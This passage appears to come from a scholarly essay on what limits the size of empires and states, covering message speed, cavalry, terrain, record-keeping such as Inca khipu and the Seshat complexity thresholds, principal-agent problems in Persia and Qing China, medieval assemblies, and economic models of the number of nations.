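In *From Populations to Empires and the Role of Technology* (2024), Taagepera and Nemčok divide history into three ages by how messages travelled. Runner Empires, from 3000 to 600 BC, relied on messengers on foot. Rider Empires, from then until about 1800, used horses, and Engineer Empires have since used steamships and the telegraph. Of the 98 major empires they list in *More People, Fewer States*, 20 are Runner Empires, 66 are Rider Empires and 12 are Engineer Empires. They add that the size of empires also depended on how skilfully rulers delegated power.

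The scheme fits best around 600 BC. *Early Rider Empires (−600 to +600)* argues that Persia's horse relays moved messages much faster than runners had, and that a major rise in the area of empires followed. It also credits the rise to the Persian practice of splitting power within each province.

The message-speed explanation fits the jump around 3000 BC less well, because people could run long before there was an Egyptian state. It also doesn't fit the last jump well. By 1750 Russia held 14 Mm² and Spain 12.5 Mm², each more than twice the size of Persia at its peak, and neither had anything faster than horses and sailing ships. Taagepera had earlier explained this jump by arguing that European technology had begun to advance faster than it could spread to the peoples Europeans were conquering.

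The largest empire of the day also varied in size between 500 BC and AD 1600, from 2.3 to 24 million km², although the horse remained the fastest way to send a long message over land. Message speed may have set an upper limit on size in this period, but it cannot explain a tenfold variation below that limit.

Taagepera and Nemčok distinguish densely populated "people empires" from the thinly populated "area empires" that nomads created once they had horses. Their square-root rule also applies to individual people empires, so one with 4 per cent of the world's land would have about 20 per cent of its people. Combined with the reach model, the rule implies that doubling message speed would quadruple an empire's land but only double its share of the world's people. This could explain why population has become concentrated more slowly than land, but not why concentration by population has hardly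 risen since AD 100, because even a slower gain should be visible after so long.

### Horses also carried soldiers

We can't tell from the rise of Persia whether faster messages or stronger armies allowed it to grow, because horses improved both at about the same time. In *Runner Empires (−3000 to −600)*, Taagepera and Nemčok date the arrival of war chariots in Egypt to around 1650 BC and the Assyrians' use of cavalry to 665 BC. Persia began to expand a little over a century later. Light cavalry reached China later still, close to the time the Qin dynasty unified the country. These dates fit a military explanation at least as well as one based on messages.

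In a 2022 article in *Science Advances*, Turchin and colleagues compared a wide range of explanations for the rise of large, complex societies. These included the management of irrigation, trade or the risk of bad harvests, as well as class conflict and war. Using Seshat data, they built a statistical model that predicts a society's complexity from its complexity and the possible drivers at an earlier date. This is better evidence than a plain correlation because the causes have to come before their effects. They tested 17 possible drivers in more than 100,000 combinations. The best-supported model combined more productive agriculture with new military technology, above all iron weapons and cavalry.

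This result is evidence against the view that communication was the main reason polities grew, but communication may still have contributed. States with cavalry also had horses for their messengers, so part of the apparent effect of cavalry could come from faster news. Social complexity also covers more than territory, including levels of hierarchy and how specialised the government is.

Seshat has a variable, *Fastest Individual Communication*, that would allow a more direct test of the reach model. It is the shortest time, in days, in which a person could travel from the capital to the most distant provincial capital. But there are only 49 records, and some of them, including the one for the East Roman Empire, are marked "undecided".

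The distance records also contain errors. One entry gives 300 km for the Golden Horde, a Mongol successor state that covered 5.5 million km² by Taagepera's estimate. Another records 650 miles in medieval Britain as 650 kilometres, and several use modern road distances. These errors needn't affect Turchin's result, which rests on other variables, but they make the present records too unreliable for a serious test of the reach model. Other quantitative evidence would not be fully independent. According to the review *Cliodynamics in indexed scientific literature (2003–2026)*, six of eight quantitative studies of social complexity draw on Seshat.

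The Americas offer a cleaner comparison because no empire there had horses before Europeans arrived. The Incas also lacked iron weapons, but with relay runners and a large road network they held 2 Mm², more than any Old World empire before 600 BC. This is the best single piece of evidence that fast messages and good roads could enlarge an empire without cavalry. But Marchetti and Ausubel report that Aztec messengers ran as fast as Inca messengers, and the Aztec empire covered less than 0.3 Mm². A circle of that size has a radius of about 300 km, little more than a day's relay from the centre, so something other than message speed must have limited the Aztecs.

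### Terrain and supply

The Inca empire was a long, thin strip along the Andes. Its total area was modest, but its ends could be two weeks from Cuzco. The speed of the runners does not explain why it stayed so narrow, because if message delay were the only limit, an empire's frontiers would lie at about the same travel time from the capital in every direction.

*Empires and Their Space* (Pines, Biran and Rüpke, 2021) asks why Eurasian rulers who claimed the whole world all stopped expanding well short of it. The essay introduces a volume in which specialists compare the major continental empires, from Achaemenid Persia onwards. It leaves out most European colonial powers, on the grounds that these usually accepted their neighbours as equals.

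Pines and colleagues divide the world of empires into five large regions: Europe, the Near East, the Indian subcontinent, the steppe of Inner Asia and continental East Asia. Mountains and deserts separate the farmland of India and East Asia from the other regions. Most "universal" rulers concentrated on their own region and accepted, openly or tacitly, that they could not absorb the lands beyond it. The Persians, the Romans, the Caliphate and above all the Mongols did cross these boundaries, some only briefly.

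Terrain limits an empire partly through delay, because mountains slow couriers as well as armies. Supply is a separate limit. An army crossing a desert uses up part of its food and fodder before it can fight, however quickly its orders arrive. A ruler may also decide that a province isn't worth garrisoning. *The scale of empire* (Scheidel, 2021) likewise links the size of empires to geography and ecology.

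These constraints were looser on the steppe. The land was poor for farming but excellent for grazing, and Pines and colleagues point out that few natural barriers separated it from neighbouring regions. Nomads could therefore move into other regions more easily than farming states could. Taagepera estimates that in 1250 the Mongols held 18 million square kilometres and Song China held 2 million, although neither could send a long message overland faster than a horse could carry it.

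Pines and colleagues conclude that so many causes affected each empire that a "one-size-fits-all" explanation of their size is all but impossible. They accept that administration was one of the limits, alongside ecology, war and economics. A faster postal system could ease part of the administrative limit, but it would enlarge an empire only where that limit was the one holding it back.

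## Writing, accounts and the state's capacity to handle information

A fast postal system lets a ruler hear sooner that a harvest has failed, but he needs stored records to find out how much grain the province owed last year, how much of it arrived, and which other province could make up the shortfall. He also needs staff who can find those records, add up the figures and compare them. A state may send messages quickly and keep poor accounts, or the reverse.

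Writing helps with both tasks. *Social Scale and Collective Computation* (Kohler, Bird and Wolpert, 2022) cites Thucydides' account of an Athenian commander in Sicily who sent his report as a letter because he feared that messengers repeating it by mouth would lose his meaning. Officials could also file the letter and check the next report against it.

### From record to tax demand

The anthropologist Jack Goody, whose work Kohler and colleagues summarise, argued that the first Mesopotamian scribes kept accounts for temples and palaces rather than writing down myths. A land register showed which fields owed tax and which were exempt, and a list of deliveries showed whether the tax had come in on time. A census shows how many households a district can send to work or fight. Money puts barley, wool and labour into one unit, so a treasury can compare what two provinces pay. It also lets the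 treasury pay a distant garrison without carting grain to it.

Goody thought that only what he called the "bureaucratic state" needed writing. The political scientist James C. Scott went further and thought even the earliest states were almost inconceivable without systematic numerical records. The Incas had no script that scholars recognise as representing speech, but they kept such records on knotted cords called khipu.

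A khipu has a main cord with other cords hanging from it. The type and position of the knots on a hanging cord show units, tens, hundreds and so on, and a gap stands for zero. Inca officials grouped households into nominal units of 10, 50, 100, 500, 1,000, 5,000 and 10,000, and each of the larger units had its own lord. Households owed the state labour. Suppose officials in Cuzco wanted 40 masons from a province of 4,000 households. The governor would ask each of the four lords of 1,000 households for ten men, and each lord would ask for one man from every 100 households. Reports went back up through the same levels, and cord-keepers added up the figures at each one.

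In *Khipu Accounting in Ancient Peru* (2005), Gary Urton and Carrie Brezine used a computer to analyse 21 khipu, the knotted cords on which the Inca kept records, from Puruchuco, an Inca administrative centre near modern Lima. Seven of them formed three levels of accounts, in which the numbers on groups of cords at one level added up to numbers on the level above. The match alone doesn't establish whether officials were adding up reports from lower levels or dividing demands from higher ones. Garcilaso de la Vega, the son of an Inca noblewoman, wrote in 1609 that even the smallest village had at least four keepers with identical records, so that none could be at fault unless all were.

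Records like these may help explain the first jump in the size of polities, around 3000 BC, which message speed explains poorly. Egypt's kings had unified a territory about 1,000 km long by around 3100 BC, and writing was one of the new state's most prominent features. But Mesopotamia also had early writing, and its cities united late and often only briefly, so writing was not enough to produce a large state, though it may have been necessary.

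### Two thresholds

*Scale and information-processing thresholds in Holocene social evolution* (Shin, Price and colleagues, 2020) is the best-known attempt to test the relation between size and record-keeping across many societies. It uses Seshat data on 285 polities in 30 regions, from the Neolithic to just before each region industrialised, with 414 observations a century or more apart. Peter Turchin and colleagues had already combined 51 variables from these data into nine characteristics. Four mainly measure size, and the others cover government, infrastructure, writing, kinds of text and money.

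Each polity is then a point in a space with nine dimensions, which nobody can draw. Principal component analysis finds the direction through the cloud of points along which they differ most, and calls it the first component. The second component is the direction, at right angles to the first, that captures most of the remaining differences. Each component has a loading for every characteristic, which here is the correlation between the two:

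| Characteristic | First component | Second component |
|---|---|---|
| Population | 0.93 | −0.25 |
| Territory | 0.85 | −0.35 |
| Population of the capital | 0.89 | −0.27 |
| Levels of hierarchy | 0.90 | −0.15 |
| Government | 0.88 | 0.09 |
| Infrastructure | 0.88 | 0.12 |
| Writing | 0.87 | 0.31 |
| Kinds of text | 0.92 | 0.24 |
| Money | 0.80 | 0.28 |

The first component accounts for 77 per cent of the variation. All nine characteristics increase with it, so Turchin's team treated it as a single scale of social complexity. The second accounts for only 6 per cent. A polity's score on it rises when writing, texts and money develop faster than population and territory, and falls when they develop more slowly.

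Shin and colleagues argued that a second component can contain a regular pattern even if it explains little of the variance. They illustrated this with points along a sine wave, where the first component captures 98 per cent of the variance but does not show the wave. They therefore ordered the polities by their first-component scores and averaged their second-component scores in overlapping windows. The average fell until the first-component score reached about −2.5, rose until about −0.5, and then fell again.

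They interpret this as three phases. Polities first grow mainly in size. At the Scale Threshold, around −2.5, their size begins to strain what people can manage by memory and speech, and they then develop mainly by improving records and exchange. Beyond the Information Threshold, around −0.5, those improvements allow them to grow mainly in size again. Upper Egypt was near the Scale Threshold around 3600 BC, as was Iceland around AD 1000.

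Kohler and colleagues later gave rough sizes for example polities near each threshold. The median population was about 23,000 at the Scale Threshold (mean 48,000) and 87,000 at the Information Threshold (mean 300,000). All of these figures are far below the populations of Han China and the Roman Empire. The thresholds, if they are real, concern how small polities became states, so they give little evidence about what limits a state that already has scribes, coins and a hundred million subjects.

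Shin and colleagues also suggest that some societies collapsed because they grew without developing better ways to handle information. Such a polity might lose coherence or lose out to better-organised rivals. They offer this as a question and say that Seshat is too small to answer it. Their main example is the Mississippian chiefdoms of North America, which repeatedly formed and broke apart, though they grant that succession disputes, war and poor maize harvests may be enough to explain this.

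The Tripolye culture of Moldova and Ukraine is another possible case. Its people built settlements of up to 15,000 inhabitants between 4100 and 3600 BC without writing or currency. Johannes Müller and colleagues found a growing mismatch between different aspects of the culture's complexity before its sudden end. However, the settlements span about five hundred years, so the lack of records can hardly have caused a quick collapse.

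### How firm is the order?

The horizontal axis is complexity, not time, so averaging different societies at each level of complexity does not show that any one of them passed through the three phases in turn. Shin and colleagues therefore traced each region's path from century to century, and found the middle rise in nearly all the Old World regions. They acknowledge that their main results come from looking at the graphs.

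The paths also follow places, which can change hands. Shin's *Supplementary Information* notes that Seshat has three observations of Iceland as an independent commonwealth and a fourth, for 1300, as part of the Danish kingdom. Iceland's recorded territory and population would jump in that century even if nothing in Iceland had grown. Beheim, Atkinson and colleagues (2021), in *Treatment of missing data determined conclusions regarding moralizing gods*, found more extreme examples in another Seshat study, where the recorded population of three Asian regions rose from a few thousand to between 18 and 22 million within a century because empires had conquered them. Such rises reflect the conqueror's size and records but don't show which of the two came first.

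The third phase has its own problem because some of the scores have a ceiling. Seshat's scale for money runs from no money through articles, tokens, precious metals and foreign coins to a polity's own coins and then paper currency. A state that prints notes cannot score higher, however much its treasury improves. Population and territory have far more room to rise. Among the most complex polities, growth in size would therefore seem to outpace improvements in record-keeping even if record-keeping kept improving. Shin and colleagues concede that such saturation might explain why the most complex polities look so alike. The argument from history depends on their finding that better information handling allowed states to grow larger, and the ceiling makes this the least secure of their findings.

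Missing values are another problem, especially for early polities. Where Seshat had no firm value, Turchin's team assigned a range of plausible ones and drew from it 20 times, producing 20 versions of the data. Shin and colleagues found that the versions differed much less than the polities did. This is reassuring about the uncertainty the team recorded, but the comparison would not detect a systematic error in the ranges themselves.

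Beheim and colleagues showed how much such choices can matter. They criticised a study of when people came to believe in gods who punish wrongdoing. In that study, 490 of 801 observations had no known value, and the researchers had counted all of them as evidence that the belief was absent. Leaving them out reversed the finding. The researchers retracted the paper, although *Testing the Big Gods hypothesis with global historical data* maintains that the original paper's main findings survive correction. Shin and colleagues did not treat unknown values as absences, but they too depend on evidence about small societies without writing, which left the fewest records.

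The choice of variables matters most for the Americas. Only six of the 30 regions are there, and only Cuzco, under the Incas, crosses the Information Threshold, with a very low score for information handling. If that score is accurate, an empire can become huge with poor records. But the archaeologist Steven Wernke objects that Seshat's coding scheme assumes signs that stand for speech, and so underrates the khipu. Given what the Puruchuco cords could do, he is probably right. If so, the scores measure how closely a society's records resembled those of Eurasia as well as how good they were.

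In the *Reviewers' Comments* published by *Nature Communications*, neither of the two referees questioned the missing values or the choice of variables. One referee, Peter Peregrine, who had made his own projection of a world state, called the data "robust" and the paper excellent. The other asked whether the cycle of size and information would continue through the Industrial Revolution. Shin and colleagues replied that it could not continue with the existing codings, and declined to speculate about what better data would show.

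Kohler and colleagues, two of whom had worked on the original paper, are more cautious than the referees. They call the two-threshold model tentative and note that averaging along the second component instead of the first would have given a different result. They also say that if poor records hold polities back, growth in size should slow before each major improvement in handling information and speed up after it, which nobody had yet tested.

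In the meantime, Kohler and colleagues asked specialists to compare the model with particular regions, and judged that the cases fit it "more or less well". This seems generous, because the Classic Maya and the Greek cities combined small polities with highly developed writing, which the model does not predict. They reply that the relevant population may be the whole network of cities in contact with one another. That is reasonable for Greece, but if the unit can change from polity to network when a case does not fit, few cases could count against the model. In Mesoamerica, Gary Feinman and David Carballo found only a weak correlation between size and writing across 30 cases, although four large increases in scale followed or coincided with new means of communication.

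A newer analysis, *Inferring Stochastic Dynamics Reveals Atypicality and Irreversibility in Social Change* (Bae, Shimao and colleagues, 2026), takes time into account. It models 25 Seshat regions between 3800 BC and AD 1800 as paths with a typical direction of change and a random part whose size depends on the society's current scale and information processing. Societies typically moved towards greater scale and better information processing, though small societies varied widely. Latium, the region around Rome, had two unusually large changes. Its scale rose sharply around 100 BC and its information processing around the turn of the era, as the Republic gave way to the emperors, which suggests that Rome built much of its administration after its conquests.

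An earlier regression by Turchin, summarised in the supplement to Shin's paper, gave a similar result. Larger populations predicted more developed writing and records a century later. The evidence is therefore stronger that large states developed records because they needed them than that records made states large. Similarly, Persia built its Royal Road after most of its conquests.

### Innis on durable and light media

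The Canadian economic historian Harold Innis thought the material people wrote on mattered too. In *Empire and Communications* (1950), he divided media by how long they last and how easy they are to carry. Stone, clay and parchment are durable, and he held that they help an empire last, through priesthoods and traditions that outlive any one king. Papyrus and paper are perishable but light, and in his view they help an empire govern a large territory, because a capital can send out orders and receive accounts in bulk. An empire has to do both, so Innis expected the most successful ones to combine the two kinds of media, each offsetting the other's weaknesses.

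The part about space can be tested where the medium changed but the region stayed the same. In China, a heavy medium evidently did not prevent a very large empire. Qin and Han officials wrote mostly on strips of bamboo and wood, and the historian Sima Qian reports that the First Emperor set himself a daily quota of documents by weight, about 30 kg in modern terms. The Han still ruled 6.5 million km² in AD 100, before paper had replaced the strips. Of the later dynasties that used paper, the Ming at their greatest extent held about as much land as the Han, and the Qing held much more.

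Innis's account of western Europe also has a problem with dates. He associated papyrus with Roman bureaucracy, and the later shift to parchment with the decentralised power of the monasteries. But the western empire had broken up by the end of the fifth century, and Frankish kings were still issuing documents on papyrus in the seventh. The shift came too late to have caused the break-up, though it may have made it harder to rebuild a central administration.

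The claim that durable media make rule last is much harder to test. Clay survives fire and damp, while papyrus and leather rot in most climates, so an empire that kept its accounts on both kinds of material now looks as if it relied on clay. It is also unclear what should count as lasting, since a priesthood can outlive several dynasties. The idea of balance between media is the hardest to test, because nearly every large empire used several media and one can always judge whether they were balanced by whether the empire survived.

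### What a state's records leave out

Scott's main work on the subject, *Seeing Like a State* (1998), is about what happens to a society when officials try to record it. Scott uses "legibility" to mean how easily a central official can identify, count and tax people and land. Before standard measures, permanent surnames and land maps existed, villages measured fields in local units, and rights to the same plot could differ by season and by family. A tax collector from the capital could not make sense of this without help from local notables, who had good reason to mislead him.

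States responded by simplifying what they recorded, and then often changed society to match the record. They imposed uniform measures and surnames, and encouraged landholding with one named owner per plot. A land map lets an official who has never seen a village work out how much tax it owes, which increases central control without adding territory.

Scott's opening example is forestry in eighteenth-century Prussia and Saxony. Officials wanted to know how much timber a forest would yield, so their tables left out the undergrowth, the game, and the fodder and medicines that villagers gathered. Foresters then planted rows of a single species, usually spruce, to fit the tables. The first generation grew very well, partly because the old mixed forest had built up the soil. In the second, yields fell by 20 to 30 per cent in many places, because the foresters had removed things that the trees depended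 on and that nobody had thought worth recording.

People also change their behaviour when they know what an official counts. After the French state began taxing houses by their doors and windows in 1798, peasants built houses with fewer openings, which made them darker and worse ventilated. Records also go out of date. The historian Ping-ti Ho showed that China's Ming dynasty seriously tried to count its population at first, but that its later registers had become lists of tax quotas with little relation to the number of people.

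Scott uses *metis*, a Greek word for skill that comes from experience, for the practical knowledge that such records omit. A farmer may know which corner of a field floods but be unable to put that knowledge into a form an official could use elsewhere. Friedrich Hayek made a related argument about economic planners in 1945. Scott accepts that famine relief and public health depend on state records. In his account, legibility leads to disaster only when rulers have great confidence in their own designs and the power to impose them, and the population is too weak to resist. He finds this combination in Soviet collectivisation and in Tanzania's forced resettlement of farmers in the 1970s.

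He chose his cases because they failed, so they cannot show how often simplification does more harm than good. But they do show that a central government can receive complete, punctual returns from every district and still make a ruinous decision if the forms omit what matters most.

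## The cost of ruling through officials and the size of states

Officials often gain by misreporting to their ruler. A governor can report a poor harvest after a good one and keep part of the crop. If he also commands the province's soldiers, he may stop sending taxes altogether. Rulers have delegated despite these risks because they need people to hear lawsuits, collect grain and lead troops in places they may never see. A governor with no authority has to write to the capital about every decision and wait weeks for an answer, but one who is given a treasury and an army may refuse to give them back.

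Taagepera thinks secession helped keep early empires small. He argues that before about 700 BC, governors without close supervision tended to become independent princes, because rulers had no reliable way to delegate power and take it back.

### Power that the king can take back

Taagepera suggests that the remedy was a hierarchy of offices. A king may be able to remove an official by letter if soldiers and clerks obey whoever holds the office. If the province obeys the man himself, because of his family or because his soldiers swore loyalty to him, the king can remove him only by force.

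The Greek historian Herodotus tells a story of how this worked in Persia. Oroetes, the satrap (provincial governor) at Sardis, had killed a neighbouring satrap and one of the king's messengers, and he had a guard of a thousand Persians. King Darius, who was new to the throne, did not want to send an army. He sent a nobleman called Bagaeus with sealed letters for the royal secretary at Sardis to read aloud. The first few were harmless. Bagaeus saw that the guards treated them with reverence, so he handed over one with an order to stop guarding Oroetes, and the guards put down their spears. The last letter contained an order to kill Oroetes, which the guards carried out.

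As further safeguards, according to Xenophon, the garrison commanders answered to the king and not to the satrap, and an inspector toured the provinces every year with an army. A satrap who wanted to rebel had to win over men whose careers depended on the king. The Persians may not have kept to this system consistently, since some later satraps commanded troops themselves and several in the west revolted in the 360s BC.

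Taagepera is cautious about how much of the jump of 600 BC is explained by this revocable delegation, as distinct from relay posts. He says only that satrapies "may have been" the Persians' secret weapon, and he infers this largely from the size of their empire. He also notes that, by the sociologist Shmuel Eisenstadt's criteria, ancient Egypt already had a bureaucracy and Persia did not yet have a full one. Assyrian kings had already broken up large provinces in the eighth century BC and appointed eunuchs, who could not found dynasties, to govern some of them, yet their empire peaked at about 1.4 Mm². Revocable delegation may have been necessary for an empire of Persia's size, but it probably predated the jump.

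Chinese dynasties divided power much further. The Ming split each province's government among three offices, for civil administration, justice and troops, and each reported separately to the capital. The Qing, who ruled from 1644 to 1911, placed governors and governors-general with overlapping duties over these offices, so that each could report on the other. Officials could not serve in their home provinces, and most moved on after a few years, before they could build a local following.

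The centre also watched the officials directly. The working paper *Size and Dynastic Decline* (Sng, 2011) reports that the Qing court reviewed every county magistrate once every three years. A magistrate could lose his post over unpaid taxes, a backlog of lawsuits or an unsolved murder. A separate agency, the Censorate, had 56 investigators for the provinces. The Board of Revenue audited local spending, even on stationery, and no court could carry out a death sentence without the emperor's approval.

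All these devices have drawbacks. A magistrate from another province might not understand the local dialect and so have to rely on clerks who had been there for decades and had their own interests. An official who expects to leave soon has reason to enrich himself quickly. Officials who are supposed to watch each other can instead collude and share the proceeds, and Qing magistrates did pass part of their takings to their superiors as gifts. Of the 139 men who served the Qianlong emperor (1736–95) as governors or governors-general, 30 were implicated in corruption scandals. Sng points out that an emperor who sets up a new agency to check the old ones then has to check the new one too.

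China's system dealt with secession much better than with embezzlement. Usurpation became extremely rare after the tenth century, and until the 1850s the Qing emperors could appoint and dismiss every official from the county magistrate upwards. They had much less control over how much those officials took from taxpayers.

### Why a large empire taxed lightly

In the published version of *Size and dynastic decline*, Sng (2014) argues that the size of China's territory made this second problem severe and forced the state to keep its taxes low. The court in Beijing set a tax quota for each county but could not track what each household owed. A magistrate could therefore add a tiny amount to every tax notice, a practice known as "spraying", and few people would notice or bother to complain. He left the local gentry alone because they could reach the censors.

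Sng's model has a ruler, his tax officials, a local elite and a population of peasants. Each official chooses a surcharge s, the share of the peasants' income that he takes for himself. If the peasants' income is Y, the chance that the ruler's review will flag him is q(s), and the punishment is U, he gains

s·Y − q(s)·U

The official raises the surcharge until the gain from a slight further increase would equal the added expected punishment. At that point Y = q′(s)·U, where q′ is the rate at which the risk rises with the surcharge. When the ruler has poor information, the risk rises slowly, so the official takes more. The ruler also has to keep the peasants from revolting. If they will rebel once they lose more than a share r of their income, the official tax rate τ cannot exceed r − s, so each extra percentage point that officials steal lowers the maximum tax rate by one point.

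For example, suppose peasants revolt once they lose more than 30 per cent of their income. In a province near the capital, officials take 5 per cent, so the ruler can tax 25 per cent. In a distant province, the risk of detection rises only half as fast, so officials take 10 per cent and the ruler can tax 20 per cent. Now let income double in both provinces. Stealing becomes more rewarding, and if the added risk grows in proportion to the surcharge, the surcharge doubles as a share of income. The ruler can still tax the near province at 20 per cent, and revenue there rises by 60 per cent. The ruler can tax the distant province at only 10 per cent, so revenue there stays the same, and any further growth in income would reduce it.

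Paying officials well enough to keep them honest may cost more than the theft does. In Sng's example, an official can extort $1,000 with a one-in-five chance of losing both the money and his wage. He will stay honest only if the wage is above $4,000. The ruler could instead punish corruption more harshly, but because his information is poor, he would also punish honest officials, who may then leave his service.

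Sng tests the model with records from 1820 for China's prefectures, the tier of government above the county. Land tax per head was lower the farther a prefecture lay from Beijing, even after allowing for population density, elevation and the prefecture's size. Counties were also sparser farther from Beijing, even after allowing for population density. Distance from the former capitals of Kaifeng and Nanjing had no comparable effect, which suggests that the Qing did not simply inherit these patterns from earlier dynasties.

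This fits the model, but Sng has no figures for extortion by prefecture, so the middle step, that officials stole more in remote places, is an inference. Beijing also lies close to the northern frontier, and dynasties that feared attack from the steppe had another reason to govern the north closely.

His second test follows revenue over time. The state's taxes would have fed and clothed 9.6 per cent of the population in 1685, 5.4 per cent in 1753 and 2.3 per cent in 1848. Part of the fall was almost automatic, because the land tax was a fixed sum of silver for each plot, while prices rose for much of the period and the population tripled between 1650 and 1850. Sng argues that the emperors could not safely raise the rates, because the burden would have fallen on peasants their officials were already squeezing. He cites an estimate that a magistrate in the early nineteenth century had an illegal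 income of 30,000 taels (ounces of silver) a year. For 1,500 magistrates that makes 45 million taels, more than the roughly 40 million in silver that reached the treasury. Such estimates are rough, and Sng grants that they are open to question.

Other economists explain the low taxes without appealing to distance. An emperor who stands above the law cannot convincingly promise to leave an honest official's savings alone. He may therefore prefer to pay low salaries, let officials keep what they squeeze out of taxpayers, and spend little on better accounting. If this is right, a ruler might not use better information technology even if he had it.

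A comparison with Japan somewhat supports Sng's explanation. Sng and Moriguchi find that Japan under the Tokugawa shoguns, also a dictatorship but much smaller than China, taxed more and provided more local public goods per head. Japan's revenue grew along with its population, while China's revenue shrank after 1750. But these are only two countries, and they differed in more than size, since hereditary lords governed most of Japan.

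Low taxes were only partly a weakness. The 2014 article *State capacity and great divergence, the case of Qing China (1644-1911)* links the empire's large size to low taxation and dynastic stability, but also treats poor information as a constraint on the state's finances. Sng takes the unified empire as given and examines the drawbacks of its size. He argues that the principal-agent problem weakened the state's control over its territory without shrinking that territory, so a remedy would first have increased central control within the existing borders.

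After 1850, the Taiping rebels overran much of southern China. To defeat them, the Qing court let provincial governors make their own decisions and keep whatever revenue remained after a fixed payment to Beijing. Revenue rose considerably, but the court could no longer take back the powers it had given away. When war with Japan broke out in 1894, only Manchuria and the province around Beijing mobilised, and in 1911 most provinces declared independence.

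### Distance and parliaments

Distance was a problem for representative assemblies as well as for autocrats. Many historians believe that assemblies made it easier for states to tax and borrow, yet they did not spread to every European state. Stasavage (2010) argues in *When Distance Mattered* that this was because members had to travel to them.

Stasavage's argument is also about supervision, but here the subjects supervise the ruler. Towns were more willing to fund a king's wars if they could check how he spent the money. This required their representatives to meet often, which was slow and expensive on medieval roads, whereas vetoing a new tax took only one meeting. Stasavage therefore expected large states to have fewer assemblies, which met less often and seldom audited spending, but size to make no difference to whether an assembly could veto taxes.

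He tested this with data on European states between 1250 and 1750. One of his measures of distance was the average straight-line distance a representative had to travel. *State Formation, Regime Change, and Economic Development* (Møller 2017) lists 24 states in the dataset, while *The Legacy of Representation in Medieval Europe for Incomes and Institutions Today* (Bologna Pavlik and Young 2017) counts 30 polities.

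All four predictions held. Assemblies in the smallest quarter of states met more than once every two years on average, and those in the largest quarter met less than once every three years. The results still held when Stasavage controlled for population and the threat of war, and when he excluded the city-states. He then used the model to predict how often regional assemblies within France met, and Møller reports that the predictions were reasonably accurate for 11 of 13 regions. The assemblies of Normandy and Brittany met more often than the size of those regions would suggest.

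This is stronger evidence than a simple correlation because state size had no effect on vetoes. If large states had weak assemblies merely because their kings were powerful, we would expect those assemblies to lack vetoes too. The pattern has exceptions. Milan and Tuscany were small but had no assembly that met Stasavage's criteria, while Poland-Lithuania, one of the largest states in Europe, had to call its parliament every two years from 1573.

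The difficulty of communicating over long distances therefore limited shared government as well as autocracy, and better communication should make both large republics and large empires easier to run. Stasavage also suggests that small states' ability to hold frequent assemblies helped them survive beside much larger neighbours. If so, distance helped keep Europe divided even where a conqueror's messengers could have covered it.

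### What size of state pays

Economists have tried to explain the size of states by weighing what a larger territory brings in against what it costs. In *A Theory of the Size and Shape of Nations* (1977), David Friedman treats rulers as collectors of revenue. A territory is worth most to the ruler who can raise the most from it after paying for collection, and that ruler will fight hardest or pay most for it. Borders should therefore come to maximise the total net revenue of all rulers.

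The best size then depends on what rulers tax, and taxing trade favours large states. Suppose 100 caravans would use a road if it were free, and each extra coin of toll turns one away. A single ruler who controls the whole road charges 50 coins per caravan and collects 2,500. If two rulers each hold half, each charges about 33, because neither bears the other's loss when traffic falls. Only about 33 caravans come, and the two rulers together collect about 2,220 coins, roughly 280 less than the single ruler.

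Land can't be moved to avoid a tax, so a state funded by land rents gains little from size. A ruler who taxes workers wants borders that are hard to cross, such as those between languages, because workers can leave. Friedman uses this reasoning to explain why trading empires were large, medieval principalities were small, and modern states are roughly national. China fits this explanation badly, since the Qing state was one of the largest empires in history but got more than 80 per cent of its revenue from land taxes.

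In *On the Number and Size of Nations* (1997), the economists Alberto Alesina and Enrico Spolaore start from what residents want. In a large state, more people share the cost of government, but more of them live under a government that does not suit them. "Distance" in the model can mean kilometres or differences in language, religion or opinion.

Imagine that the world's people live evenly spread along a line of length 1, and set their total number at 1. Government is worth g to someone who lives right beside it. That value falls with distance l to g(1 − al), so a measures how much distance matters. Every state costs k to run, whatever its size. If there are N equal states, each with its capital in the middle, then:

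- each state has length 1/N, and the average person lives 1/(4N) from the capital
- the average loss from distance is ga/(4N)
- the cost of all the governments, shared among everyone, is kN per person

Adding a state is worthwhile as long as it reduces the loss from distance by more than k. The total cost is lowest when ga/(4N²) = k, which gives

N = ½√(ga/k)

This is the efficient number of states in the model, apart from rounding to a whole number.

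If ga/k is 160,000, the formula gives 200 states, close to the number that exist today. A technology that made distance matter half as much would reduce the number to 141. For a single state to remain, distance would have to matter 40,000 times less. The number responds more strongly on a flat surface than on a line, because average distance changes with the square root of a state's area. There, halving a would leave 126 states, and a would have to fall by a factor of about 2,800 to leave one. In both cases, halving the effect of distance reduces the number of states by less than half.

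Technology can also favor more, smaller states. If it halves k, the fixed cost of running a state, the efficient number of states rises from 200 to 283, because small states can now afford their own governments. If it halves both a and k, the number stays at 200. AI systems that did the work of officials might well lower both. Faster messages reduce only the part of a that comes from physical distance, so they would not make a province any less opposed to the capital's religion.

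In the model, democracy raises the number of states because a split raises everyone's tax equally but benefits some people more than others. When a country of length L divides into two equal halves, everyone's tax rises by k/L. The average distance to a capital falls from L/4 to L/8, so with the numbers above, the split raises average welfare only if the country covers more than 1/141 of the line. But half the people live beyond the sites of the new capitals, and their distance to a capital falls by L/4, twice the average gain. A majority therefore benefits once the country is larger than 1/200 of the line, which is the efficient size. People near the old capital lose, because they pay more tax for a government that suits them less. A dictator who does not need the support of people at the edges can ignore their wish to leave. Alesina and Spolaore therefore conclude that democratisation leads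 to secessions and usually to more countries than would be efficient.

In an Independent Institute review of their 2003 book, *The Size of Nations*, Friedman objects that the second conclusion, that voters will choose too many states, depends on the loss from distance rising linearly. If the loss instead rises ever more steeply, he argues, a small minority at the edges suffers very badly but lacks the votes to secede, so democracy can produce countries that are too large. The model therefore gives good reason to expect that voters will choose the wrong number of states, but weaker reason to think the number will always be too high.

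Free trade raises the efficient number of states by making access to markets depend less on a country's size. When borders block trade, people in a large country have more partners to trade with, which is a reason to stay in it. The model can include this as an income gain of m/N per person, where m is larger the more borders obstruct trade. The efficient number of states becomes ½√((ga − 4m)/k). If m/k is 30,000 in the earlier example, the efficient number is 100. With completely free trade, m is zero and the number rises to 200, because a small country can then sell to the whole world.

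The historical record supports this only in part. Gancia, Ponzetto and Ventura (2016), in *Globalization and Political Structure*, note that the number of countries fell from 125 to 54 between 1830 and 1914, when trade was expanding rapidly, whereas since 1950 trade and the number of states have both grown. They explain both periods by the falling cost of trading over distance, which makes borders a greater hindrance to trade. Governments can respond by removing a border or by making it easier to trade across. In the nineteenth century, many borders disappeared when one state absorbed another. Since 1950, trade agreements have lowered the cost of crossing borders while leaving the states on both sides independent.

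## What the telegraph and radio did to empires

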